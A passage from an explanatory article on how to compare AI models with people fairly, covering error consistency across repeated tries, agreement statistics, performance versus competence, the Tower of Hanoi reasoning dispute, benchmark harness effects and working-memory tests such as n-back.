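The last two rows are calculations, not results. If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right with probability 0.97⁴ = 0.885 and 16 in a row with probability 0.97¹⁶ = 0.61. The measured 85.8% is close to the first figure only by coincidence, because a family requires 16 right answers. The models were much more consistent than independent errors would make them, failing repeatedly on some prompts and almost never on others. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model,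 got 97.8% of single answers right and 92.4% of families, where independent errors would have given about 70%.

A drop from 97% to 86% is partly arithmetic, since any test taker who makes occasional mistakes will do worse when all sixteen answers have to be right. The drop still matters to someone who needs every answer to be right, and it was much larger for weaker models. Kelly and colleagues report that family pass@4 exceeded family pass^4 by 7.6 to 80.1 points, depending on the model.

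The four prompts in a family are similar, so they provide less information than four unrelated ones. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes how the researchers allowed for this in their confidence intervals. They drew whole families at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the score. They did this 10,000 times to see how much the score varied.

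Faisal reports that human raters tried the questions once and averaged 90.8%. The best models scored higher than that on a single try, although their scores also cover the variants and the raters' average covers only the original questions. The 85.8% has no human counterpart because people didn't take the test under the same rule. If people's errors were independent, they would get all 16 answers right in only 0.908¹⁶ = 21% of families. But someone who sees the same question four times will probably remember the first answer and repeat it, so the true figure could be much higher. Giving each person all four variants once would be more informative.

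The choice of questions favoured people. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models available in spring 2026 got it wrong in four tries, and it stayed in the benchmark only if at least three of four raters got it right. This makes the models' lead on single tries more impressive, but their failure rates can't be applied to easy questions in general, because the makers searched for ones that models get wrong.

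Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that the two largest types of error were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Visual errors are common partly because 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include pictures. But if those prompts produced at least 73% of the errors, models went wrong about twice as often on prompts with pictures as on the others. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

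#### Repeated tries on longer tasks

Errors also cluster when models work as agents. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports results for Anthropic's Sonnet on 87 tasks, with five runs of each. Sonnet passed 19.3% of single runs. If the runs had been independent, it would have passed all five runs of a task about 0.03% of the time, but it did so on 12 tasks (13.8%). It passed another 12 tasks in some runs but not all. A single run of each task couldn't have shown which passes Sonnet would repeat.

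A stronger model may be better mainly because it is more consistent. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), models diagnosed the causes of faults, with three runs per case. Depending on the method, the weaker model, Luna, solved 32% to 36% of cases on some runs but not all. For the stronger model, Sol, this share was 7% to 8%. The share of cases solved at least once (pass@3) was only 2 to 7 points higher for Sol, so reporting pass@3 alone would have missed most of the improvement.

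Relying on a single run can also reverse a comparison with people. Luna's three runs with one method scored 62%, 69% and 76%. If specialists had averaged 70%, a tester who ran Luna once might have reported that it was clearly worse or clearly better than they were. SimpleBench averages five runs per model for its leaderboard, which reduces this problem but not the uncertainty from testing only nine people.

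### Equal scores with different mistakes

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 questions right. They might fail on the same 20 questions, or on 40 different ones between them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa distinguishes these cases. It starts from the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

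Two test takers who each have 80% accuracy would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions if their errors were unrelated. If they fail on exactly the same questions, their agreement is 100% and kappa is 1. If they share no errors, they agree on 60% of questions, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25.

A person and a model can catch each other's mistakes if they fail on different questions, but a second opinion adds little if they fail on the same ones. The same applies to several models. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents examples from a test of visual judgment. In one, models were shown a photograph of a library shelf and asked whether two more books would fit. The books would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three tries that there was too little space. A vote among the three models would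 not have corrected the error, although Elorian picked these examples, so they don't show how common shared errors are.

Kappa treats all wrong answers alike. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can also compare which wrong answers people and models choose. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) compared 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany with vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results don't describe the best models of late 2026. Children and models did six tasks: mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, matrix reasoning (completing a pattern of images), mental rotation of shapes, and theory of mind (working out what characters in a story believe or feel).

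Even the overall scores took some work to compare, because the children didn't all answer the same questions. The software chose harder questions for children who were doing well. Tan and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that gives each child an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer is

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

A child whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a child whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The versions used for scoring also allowed for lucky guesses. With the estimates of ability and difficulty, the researchers could predict how every child would have done on every question.

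Larger models were generally more accurate. They did well in vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics, but every model scored close to chance on mental rotation. More capable models also tended to have a pattern of difficulty across tasks that was more like the children's. But even the commercial models' patterns resembled the children's less than those of two random halves of the children resembled each other.

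Within a task, the correlation between what was easy for children and what was easy for models was mostly positive but small. In mathematics, children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. In mental rotation, children did better on flat shapes than on three-dimensional ones, while models showed the opposite pattern. A child and a model with the same mathematics score could therefore have quite different gaps in their knowledge, and a teacher who used the score to predict which exercises the model would fail, as one might for a child, would often be wrong.

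To compare the wrong answers themselves, Tan and colleagues ran each model at least ten times on every question and shuffled the answer options between runs. They then measured how far the model's choices differed from those of children at a given ability level, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ dᵢ ln(dᵢ / mᵢ),

where dᵢ is the share of children who chose option i and mᵢ is the share of the model's runs that did. If the shares are identical, D is 0. Suppose 70% of children choose the right answer, 20% choose B, 5% choose C and 5% choose D. A model chooses the right answer 70% of the time too, but picks B on 5% of runs and C on 20%. Its accuracy is identical to the children's, yet D is 0.21.

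In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models made mistakes most like those of lower-ability children, who were often younger, and larger models were closer to higher-ability children. Vocabulary and matrix reasoning showed no such trend, and the similarity depended more on the particular model. So a model with a six-year-old's score doesn't necessarily "think like a six-year-old", because its errors resemble a young child's only on some tasks.

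If a model never picks an option that some children pick, mᵢ is zero and D has no finite value, so the researchers added 10⁻¹² to every share. If 5% of children chose an option and the model never did, that option then adds about 1.2 to D, nearly six times the whole difference in the example above. With as few as ten runs per question, a model can easily miss such an option by chance. Large values of D may therefore partly reflect how consistent a model is and how few times the researchers ran it.

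GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors on the mathematics questions in the item-by-item analysis, so Tan and colleagues couldn't calculate whether the questions that were hard for children were also hard for these models.

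## Same task, same conditions: performance and underlying ability

Two test takers can answer the same questions and still face different tasks. One may have practised, be allowed scratch paper, or have to answer in an awkward format. Psychologists and linguists therefore distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity. For example, a native speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s.

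Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected the distinction between performance and underlying ability, although psychologists who study infants and animals rely on it. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, even if they know that things fall. When researchers use a puppet show to test this, babies look longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface, so they do seem to expect things to fall. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but that could be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence of a real difference than his failure to speak.

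Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison between people and machines fair. A researcher can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each the version of the task that suits it. Zhou and Firestone took the second approach with image classifiers. Some classifiers label a pattern of meaningless noise "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "some grey bars". When people had to choose from such labels too, they picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict. Researchers who study rewards already use the third approach when they give rats water and adults money, because money would not motivate a rat.

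Some differences remain after these adjustments. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine image-classifying networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People find the second task trivial, and neither differences in eyesight nor a restricted list of answers explains the gap.

### Nested grammar: who had practised?

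In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one subject and verb ("man" and "holds") sit inside another pair ("keys" and "are"). Many linguists consider the ability to handle such nesting central to human language. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested this ability in four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model (*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, 2021). They stopped the sentence just before a verb and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the right form ("holds") and the wrong one ("hold").

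The largest GPT-2 made almost no errors when the sentences lacked the words "near the cabinet". With three such words added, all four models did worse than chance on the inner verb in one combination, where the inner subject was singular and the nouns on both sides were plural ("the keys that the man near the cabinets ..."). Guessing would be right about half the time, so a lower score suggests that the plural nouns misled the models.

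The human results came from an earlier experiment with 61 Italian psychology students, reported by Lakretz and other colleagues in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). The students also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they did better than chance. The test conditions for the students and the models were very different.

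| | Students | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Italian | English |
| Task | Report whether a sentence contained an error | Give the right verb form a higher probability |
| Practice | 40 trials before each of two sessions | None |
| Feedback | After every trial | None |
| Reading | One word every half second | All the preceding words available at once |

Although the reading conditions favoured GPT-2, the students had the advantage of practice and feedback. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how Lampinen (2023) tested whether the practice mattered. Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a later model from DeepMind, several example sentences before each test sentence, and it did better than the students even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that, even after practice, the students seemed to perform close to chance the first few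 times they met a difficult structure.

Lakretz and colleagues' measurements remain valid. GPT-2 failed without examples, and because Lampinen tested a different model, the retest doesn't show that GPT-2 had a hidden ability. GPT-3, which is much larger, also did no better than chance without examples. But Lakretz and colleagues' broader conclusion was about Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, Chinchilla and most current language models, and Chinchilla is a counterexample.

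The examples may have taught Chinchilla the pattern during the retest, which would then have measured quick learning rather than grammar. But the students also had practice and feedback, and their poor start suggests that they needed it. To measure grammar without any learning during the test, a researcher would have to withhold the examples from the model and the practice and feedback from the students.

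### Explaining away failures and successes

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the nested-grammar case to illustrate a bias that they call auxiliary oversight. A person with this bias assumes that whenever a model fails a test of some ability, it lacks the ability. Several other things can cause a failure:

- The format may demand a second skill. Hu and Frank (2024) tested models' grammar by asking which of two numbered sentences was better English, and also by checking which sentence the model gave a higher probability. The second method often gave better results, because the model didn't have to make an explicit judgment about grammar.
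- The model may have too little room to compute. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the "glow sticks" or the "jars" were too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct.
- Another process may interfere. Small networks trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face) can learn a general method while answers they memorised earlier still disrupt it.

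These explanations can become excuses, since anyone can suggest some obstacle after a model fails. A researcher who blames an obstacle should therefore remove it and check whether the score rises. The change mustn't do the work being tested. Scratch paper is a fair aid in a multiplication test because the student still has to multiply, whereas a calculator would make the test pointless. If the score doesn't rise after several such attempts, the model probably lacks the ability, as Nim did.

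The second bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny that a model has an ability because it succeeds by a different method from people. They judge the ability by how general the method is, regardless of whether it resembles a human one. They argue that a model that learns a general procedure for addition can add even if no person uses that procedure, because it works on new numbers. A model that looks up its answers in a huge table of memorised sums can't add, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the table.

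The table of sums illustrates the opposite error, crediting a model with an ability because it got the right answers. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a German horse who answered arithmetic questions in the early 1900s by tapping a hoof. He knew when to stop by watching for small, unintended movements by the questioner, and he failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer.

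Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, uses the horse as a warning in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She considers AI a kind of "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers don't yet have adequate ways to measure it. She proposes adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who also can't reliably explain how they reached an answer. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* lists several other researchers with similar proposals.

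In practice this means running control experiments, like hiding the questioner from the horse. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles such as "If A B C D becomes A B C E, what does I J K L become?" As a control, Lewis and Mitchell gave models the same kind of puzzle with the alphabet in a shuffled order, and the models did worse. They concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. A model trained on many examples of the ordinary alphabet might do well on the original puzzles without that ability.

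Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet, so this may be easier for them. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. A researcher could test the explanation by numbering the letters in the prompt. If the models' performance recovered, that would show counting was the obstacle. If it didn't, Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion would look much stronger.

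### The dispute over long puzzles

The same disagreement became much more public in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published a study of puzzles. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Adding disks therefore makes the puzzle longer without changing its rules.

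In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, so the scores don't describe current models. The researchers analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt counted as correct only if all its moves were legal and it reached the goal.

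Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then dropped to nearly zero. Near that point the models also began writing less reasoning, although most were far below their output limit. When the researchers put a step-by-step solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

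*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely with the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the test. Its main objections were to the length of the answers, the puzzles with no solution, and the demand for a full list of moves.

#### Length of the answers

Lawsen estimates that a move takes about 10 tokens to write. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000. Thirteen disks need about 82,000 tokens, so the limit makes thirteen or more disks impossible, and the revised version of Apple's paper leaves those sizes out. But Lawsen concedes that most models had collapsed before nine disks, which need only about 5,100 tokens.

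Lawsen's fallback argument is that the models stopped early to keep their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. This probably explains some failures, but it doesn't explain well the illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues describe in their response to critics. With eight disks, the first of these typically came at around move 40 of 255.

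The all-or-nothing scoring makes the collapse look more sudden than it was. Solving nine disks means solving eight disks twice, with one move in between. If a model is equally likely to make a mistake on every move, an extra disk roughly squares its chance of a perfect solution. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks on 18.2% of attempts, which corresponds to getting about 99.3% of moves right. With the same reliability, it would solve nine disks on about 3.3% of attempts (0.182²) and would have about a 43% chance of no success in 25 attempts. Shojaee and colleagues report that R1 collapsed at nine disks, which is roughly what we'd expect if its reliability per move hadn't changed.

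*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses nine families of puzzles and includes later models such as GPT-5 Pro, also points out that small errors compound quickly as disks are added. The failures are still real, since a model that gets 99.3% of moves right can't be trusted to make a thousand in a row without a mistake. But saying that a model slips about once in 150 moves is different from saying that it cannot reason beyond eight disks.

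#### Puzzles with no solution

In the River Crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that with six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. The Apple researchers had tested models on such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure, even if a model recognised that the task was impossible.

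The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this doesn't affect their main finding, because most models failed with just three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. This is the strongest remaining evidence for Apple's conclusion. An 11-move answer is too short for length to be the problem, and a model that got 99.3% of moves right would complete all 11 about 93% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong by about move 4, although it could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

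Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer River Crossing puzzles of this size in training because such puzzles are rarer on the web. If so, the models' long runs of correct Hanoi moves may partly reflect familiarity with a famous puzzle, and their results on the easier-looking River Crossing puzzles may be better evidence of how they plan.

#### Writing the moves or writing the program

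Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models wrote it with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. This shows that the format of the answer matters a great deal. But many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model could write one from memory. The result is also consistent with Apple's finding that giving models the method didn't help them, since a model can have the method and still make errors when it carries out hundreds of steps itself.

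Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They compare this to an exam in which students have to integrate by hand because the teacher, who already knows the answer, wants to see whether they understand integration. Excluding tools is reasonable for measuring how well a model carries out steps unaided, but less reasonable for finding out whether it can solve a long problem at work, where it would normally be able to run code.

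Later results fit both positions. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on logical circuits of adjustable depth. Without tools, both models still collapsed at large depths. When they could write and run code, they solved all ten of the shallow problems and were much more stable on the deep ones.

No people attempted the puzzles in Apple's study, so we can't use it to judge whether the models were worse than people. A person who had to dictate 1,023 moves without pegs, paper or a chance to correct errors would very likely make mistakes too. A fair comparison would put people under the same restrictions, or give the model a board that shows the position after each move.

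### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

The question of fair conditions also arises with the more recent ARC-AGI-3 games. These games have no instructions in natural language, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another one.

The harness runs a game as a series of separate requests to the model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that the standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the second harness uses an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. Without the adapter, Astra has only its notes from earlier requests, rather like a chess player who must hand the game to someone else after each move with only a written summary.

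The 62.7% therefore measures how well Astra plays using generic software that any model could use, and the 99.9% measures how well it plays when it keeps its earlier reasoning.

ARC Prize compares Astra with people by counting the actions each uses. Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels, according to AGI Society. ARC Prize's short announcement left out this measure, and neither source specifies the harness.

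People remember what they tried and why from one move to the next. The 99.9% is the fairer figure for judging whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game as well as a person, because it comes from conditions closer to the human ones. Preserving the model's own reasoning gives it no information about the games, so the adapter is more like scratch paper than a calculator. The comparison would be less fair if the harness contained hints about the rules or a separate program that searched for solutions.

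The 62.7% score is useful for comparing Astra with another company's model because both models use the same software. But the same software may not suit both equally well, just as the same reward doesn't suit rats and people equally well. If one model depends heavily on its hidden reasoning and another writes better notes, the standard harness gives the second an advantage. A fuller comparison would report each model's score with the standard harness and with its own best one. For someone planning to use Astra in a product, the most relevant score is the one from the harness that most resembles the product.

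OpenAI's next version shows the same pattern. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The gap between the two scores shrank from 37.2 points to 29.7 only because the standard score rose. The adapted score had almost no room to improve, so we can no longer use it to tell which version is better.

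### FlowBench: real and simulated scenes

The harness matters less when people and models both answer a single question about a picture, but other differences remain. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can imagine the result of a movement. Each question shows a scene, describes how one object would move, and asks about the scene afterwards, for example whether the object would be closer to the camera than another one. Some scenes come from videos of robots handling objects on real tables, and others from simulated homes. Twelve people answered from the same pictures and descriptions.

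| Who | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 77.2% | 64.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest reasoning effort | 89.9% | 60.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, lowest reasoning effort | 85.3% | 56.6% |
| Three open models after training on simulated scenes | 59.6% to 67.7% | 76.3% to 76.7% |
| Guessing | 37.6% | 35.8% |

On real scenes, Astra beat people by 12.7 points overall and in every category of question. On simulated scenes, people beat all the base models (those without special training on FlowBench's questions). That lead is much less certain, because it is based on 120 human answers and the 95% confidence interval for people, 55.3% to 72.2%, includes Astra's score. As in HUME, the interval also doesn't account for the small number of people, at most twelve. If every category counts equally, people's lead over Astra shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.0.

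People and models also answered different subsets of the questions. On real scenes, people gave 403 answers to 240 of the 1,083 questions, while Astra answered half of the questions and Claude Fable 5.1 a fifth. Liu and colleagues therefore call the comparisons with people "indicative". Answering an easier subset could easily explain a lead of 4 points, but probably not all of a 12.7-point lead. Scoring everyone only on the questions they all answered would remove this doubt.

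As a control, FlowBench also showed models the scene after the movement and asked the same question, so they had nothing to imagine. On real scenes, this raised Astra's accuracy by 3.1 points, eliminating about 30% of its errors. Most of its remaining errors therefore come from reading the picture. On simulated scenes, seeing the result didn't help the leading models. They struggled to judge distances there, so their low scores are poor evidence that they can't imagine movement.

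People made errors for a different reason, which is that they often answered as if nothing had moved. They got 84% of questions right when the movement left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5% when it changed the answer. Two participants also found it unnatural to judge distances in centimetres from one picture, so those questions could have lowered the human score for reasons unrelated to imagination. But even at its lowest reasoning effort, Astra was also 7 points ahead on questions about relations, such as left and right or which object is closer, so the centimetre questions don't explain its whole lead.

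The models trained on simulated scenes beat people on questions about such scenes by more than 12 points, but they had learned from about 420,000 questions of the same kinds, and the people had no comparable practice. In the nested-grammar experiment, only the people had practised. On real scenes, which weren't part of their training, the same models scored about 10 to 18 points below people.

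## Working memory: does the same test measure the same thing?

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds and work with it, as people do when they add up a bill without paper. Its capacity is small, and people with more of it tend to be better at solving new problems, so intelligence tests include it. Language models often get very high scores on working memory tests, but the test material usually stays in the model's input while it answers, whereas a person has to remember it.

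### Digit span and the n-back task

In a digit span test, an examiner reads out a string of digits, such as 5, 8, 2, and the person repeats it. In the backward version, the person reverses the digits (2, 8, 5), and in the sequencing version, they put them in ascending order (2, 5, 8). The strings get longer until the person fails. Repeating digits forward mainly requires holding them in memory, while the other two versions also require rearranging them.

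In the n-back task, letters appear one at a time, and the person decides whether each letter matches the one n places earlier. Here is a short 2-back sequence:

| Step | Letter shown | Letter two back | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | none | no match |
| 2 | T | none | no match |
| 3 | K | K | match |
| 4 | R | T | no match |
| 5 | T | K | no match |
| 6 | R | R | match |

At each step the person has to add the new letter to memory and drop the oldest one. Step 5 can mislead them because T appeared earlier, but three places back. Psychologists call such a letter a lure.

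Someone who answers "match" every time catches every match, so researchers also count false alarms, which are "match" answers to letters that don't match. They combine the two rates in a score called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who catches 84% of matches and gives false alarms on 16% of the other letters has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. Guessing gives 0.

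### Reading instead of remembering

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once, including the instructions, the conversation so far and its own answers. A digit string or a sequence of 24 letters easily fits. Whenever the model produces a token, it can look back at any earlier part of this text through a mechanism called attention. A model that repeats nine digits is therefore copying text that is still there, like a person reading the digits from a card. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests measure the use of the context window, not working memory.

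Whether a test measures the same thing in models and people matters for the most quoted comparison with human norms, *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*. In it, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) converted parts of the WAIS-IV, a standard IQ test for adults, into prompts for ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two clinical psychologists scored the answers against norms for people aged 25 to 29. The models are now old, so the scores don't show how current models perform.

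| WAIS-IV index (average person = 100) | Gemini Nano, a small model | The other models |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 89 | 114 to 145 |
| Working memory | 95 | 139 to 150 |
| Perceptual reasoning (six models that accept images) | not tested | 50 to 81 |

A working-memory index of 139 is at the 99.5th percentile. All ten models, including Gemini Nano, repeated nine digits forward, the longest string in the test, which only 17.5% of people in the comparison age group can do. But Gemini Nano could reverse no more than three digits, which about 98% of people can do, and it failed every item that required sorting letters and numbers. Only about 1% of people have a six-digit gap between their forward and backward spans. An examiner could reasonably expect a person who repeats nine digits to reverse more than three, but that expectation would be wrong for Gemini Nano.

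Most of the larger models could also reverse eight digits, the longest backward string. This shows that they were good at transforming strings in their context, but it doesn't show whether they could have held the strings in memory. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that access to the full context gave models an advantage on some subtests.

More recent models show the same pattern. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with published human data on 13 psychological tasks. Models correctly repeated nine digits in order 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. When the task was to repeat three digits backward, models were right 61% of the time and people 96%. The difference between forward and backward accuracy was smaller in the nine largest models that answer without writing out their reasoning. The study didn't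 include closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude, so these figures don't describe the best models of late 2026.

### The dispute over n-back

Results on the n-back task are harder to dismiss as mere reading, because models make mistakes even though every letter stays visible. In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, 50 sequences of 24 letters, each with eight matches, at every level from 1-back to 3-back. The model's d′ fell to about 1 at 3-back, the threshold the researchers had chosen for a capacity limit. Human performance also drops markedly at 3-back, so they concluded that ChatGPT had a limit "strikingly similar" to people's.

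In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) suspected that weaker models were doing a different task from the one they were given. To check, they used the same sequences but had each model name the letter it was comparing with the current one.

| Model | Right letter, 1-back | Right letter, 2-back | Right letter, 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
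| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

On the 2-back task, Qwen almost always named the letter one place back instead of two. A person who did that would have misunderstood the instructions, and we wouldn't conclude anything about their memory. Gemma started with the right task but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through a sequence. When Hu and Lewis replaced its earlier answers with 1-back responses, it drifted more, so its earlier mistakes were probably causing later ones.

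Drift, in which a model stops following an instruction as other material accumulates, is harder to classify than plain misunderstanding. One theory attributes the limits of human working memory to a limited ability to control attention despite distractions, and under that theory drift might count as a working memory failure. Hu and Lewis claim only that poor comprehension explains at least part of the low scores.

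They also tested Llama at 10-back, far beyond the level where people start to struggle. After seeing worked examples of every level up to 10-back, it named the right letter 72% of the time and gave the right verdict ("identical" or "different") 85% of the time. The 85% is less impressive than it looks, because only 8 of the 24 letters match, so a model that always answered "different" would be right 67% of the time. The 72% is much stronger evidence, because a random guess would rarely name the right letter.

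#### Why models fail with the letters in view

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), Dongyu Gong, who was first author of the ChatGPT study three years earlier, tested 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each prompt contained three solved sequences and showed the correct answers for all earlier steps, so a model's mistakes could not affect its later answers. The models still got worse as n grew, with median d′ falling from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. A model's answers fit a different n better than the assigned one in only 14 of 90 cases, so misunderstanding the task can't fully explain the decline.

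Most of the mistakes were on lures. In the 2-back task, the median model answered "match" for 79% of lures one place away from the right position, but for only 4% of other non-matching letters. This could happen because the model compares the current letter with the wrong earlier one, or because other letters interfere with its answer even when it compares the right ones.

Gong could tell these apart by examining the models' internal activity, which showed that the models had the necessary information but failed to use it. When models missed a real match at 2-back, the components most important for the task had attended to the wrong place in only 16% of cases. A simple classifier using this activity could also distinguish matches from lures almost perfectly, although the models' answers barely distinguished them.

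Gong then changed the models' internal activity directly. Concentrating attention on fewer positions raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Partly erasing the identity of every letter except the target raised it by 0.60. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, d′ at 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38. This is good evidence that interference causes the errors, but erasure isn't a practical fix because the experimenter has to know in advance which letter matters.

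Some psychologists explain the limits of human working memory in a similar way. They propose that people still have the items in memory, but that the items interfere with one another when a person tries to recall one. The n-back task may therefore measure the ability to select one item among similar ones in both people and models, even though only people also have to retain the letters.

Hou and colleagues' results support this idea less. Their models also mistook lures for matches, but they answered "match" to 33% of ordinary non-matching letters at 2-back, compared with 7% for people. They answered "match" only 5 percentage points more often for real matches than for lures, compared with 37 points for people. Only the three models that wrote out their reasoning before answering distinguished real matches from lures better than people did.

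The 33% is also far above the 4% that Gong found. The test conditions probably explain much of this difference. Gong's models saw solved examples, and Gong set each model's threshold for answering "match" on separate sequences. Hou and colleagues gave their models no practice. A researcher's conclusions about how human the errors look could depend heavily on which set-up they used.

### Old values and new ones

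Interference also matters outside the laboratory. If a patient's record lists blood pressures of 120, then 128, then 125, a nurse who asks for the latest reading needs 125. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested models on a large version of this problem. A model read a stream of entries that gave each of 46 labels between 3 and 400 values, in mixed order, and then had to report the last value for every label.

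Each time the number of updates doubled, accuracy fell by roughly the same amount. Most of the wrong answers were older values of the right label. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models, but a longer context window made no significant difference. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun kept the length of the text constant. A model's context window is therefore a poor measure of its working memory. It limits how much text the model can receive, but the model may confuse the current value with an old one well before reaching that limit.

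Wang and Sun contrast this with earlier research on people, in which interference levelled off and telling people to ignore old information helped. Similar instructions barely helped the models. But the comparison with people is loose, because the stream has 18,400 entries (400 updates for each of 46 labels) and nobody could follow it from memory. The experiment shows a weakness in models from mid-2025, but it doesn't show that people would do better on the same task.

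### Remembering something that nobody wrote down

Testing retention itself requires removing the visible record. Huang and colleagues did this by asking 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. They then asked each question from "Is it 1?" to "Is it 10?" in 200 separate conversations.

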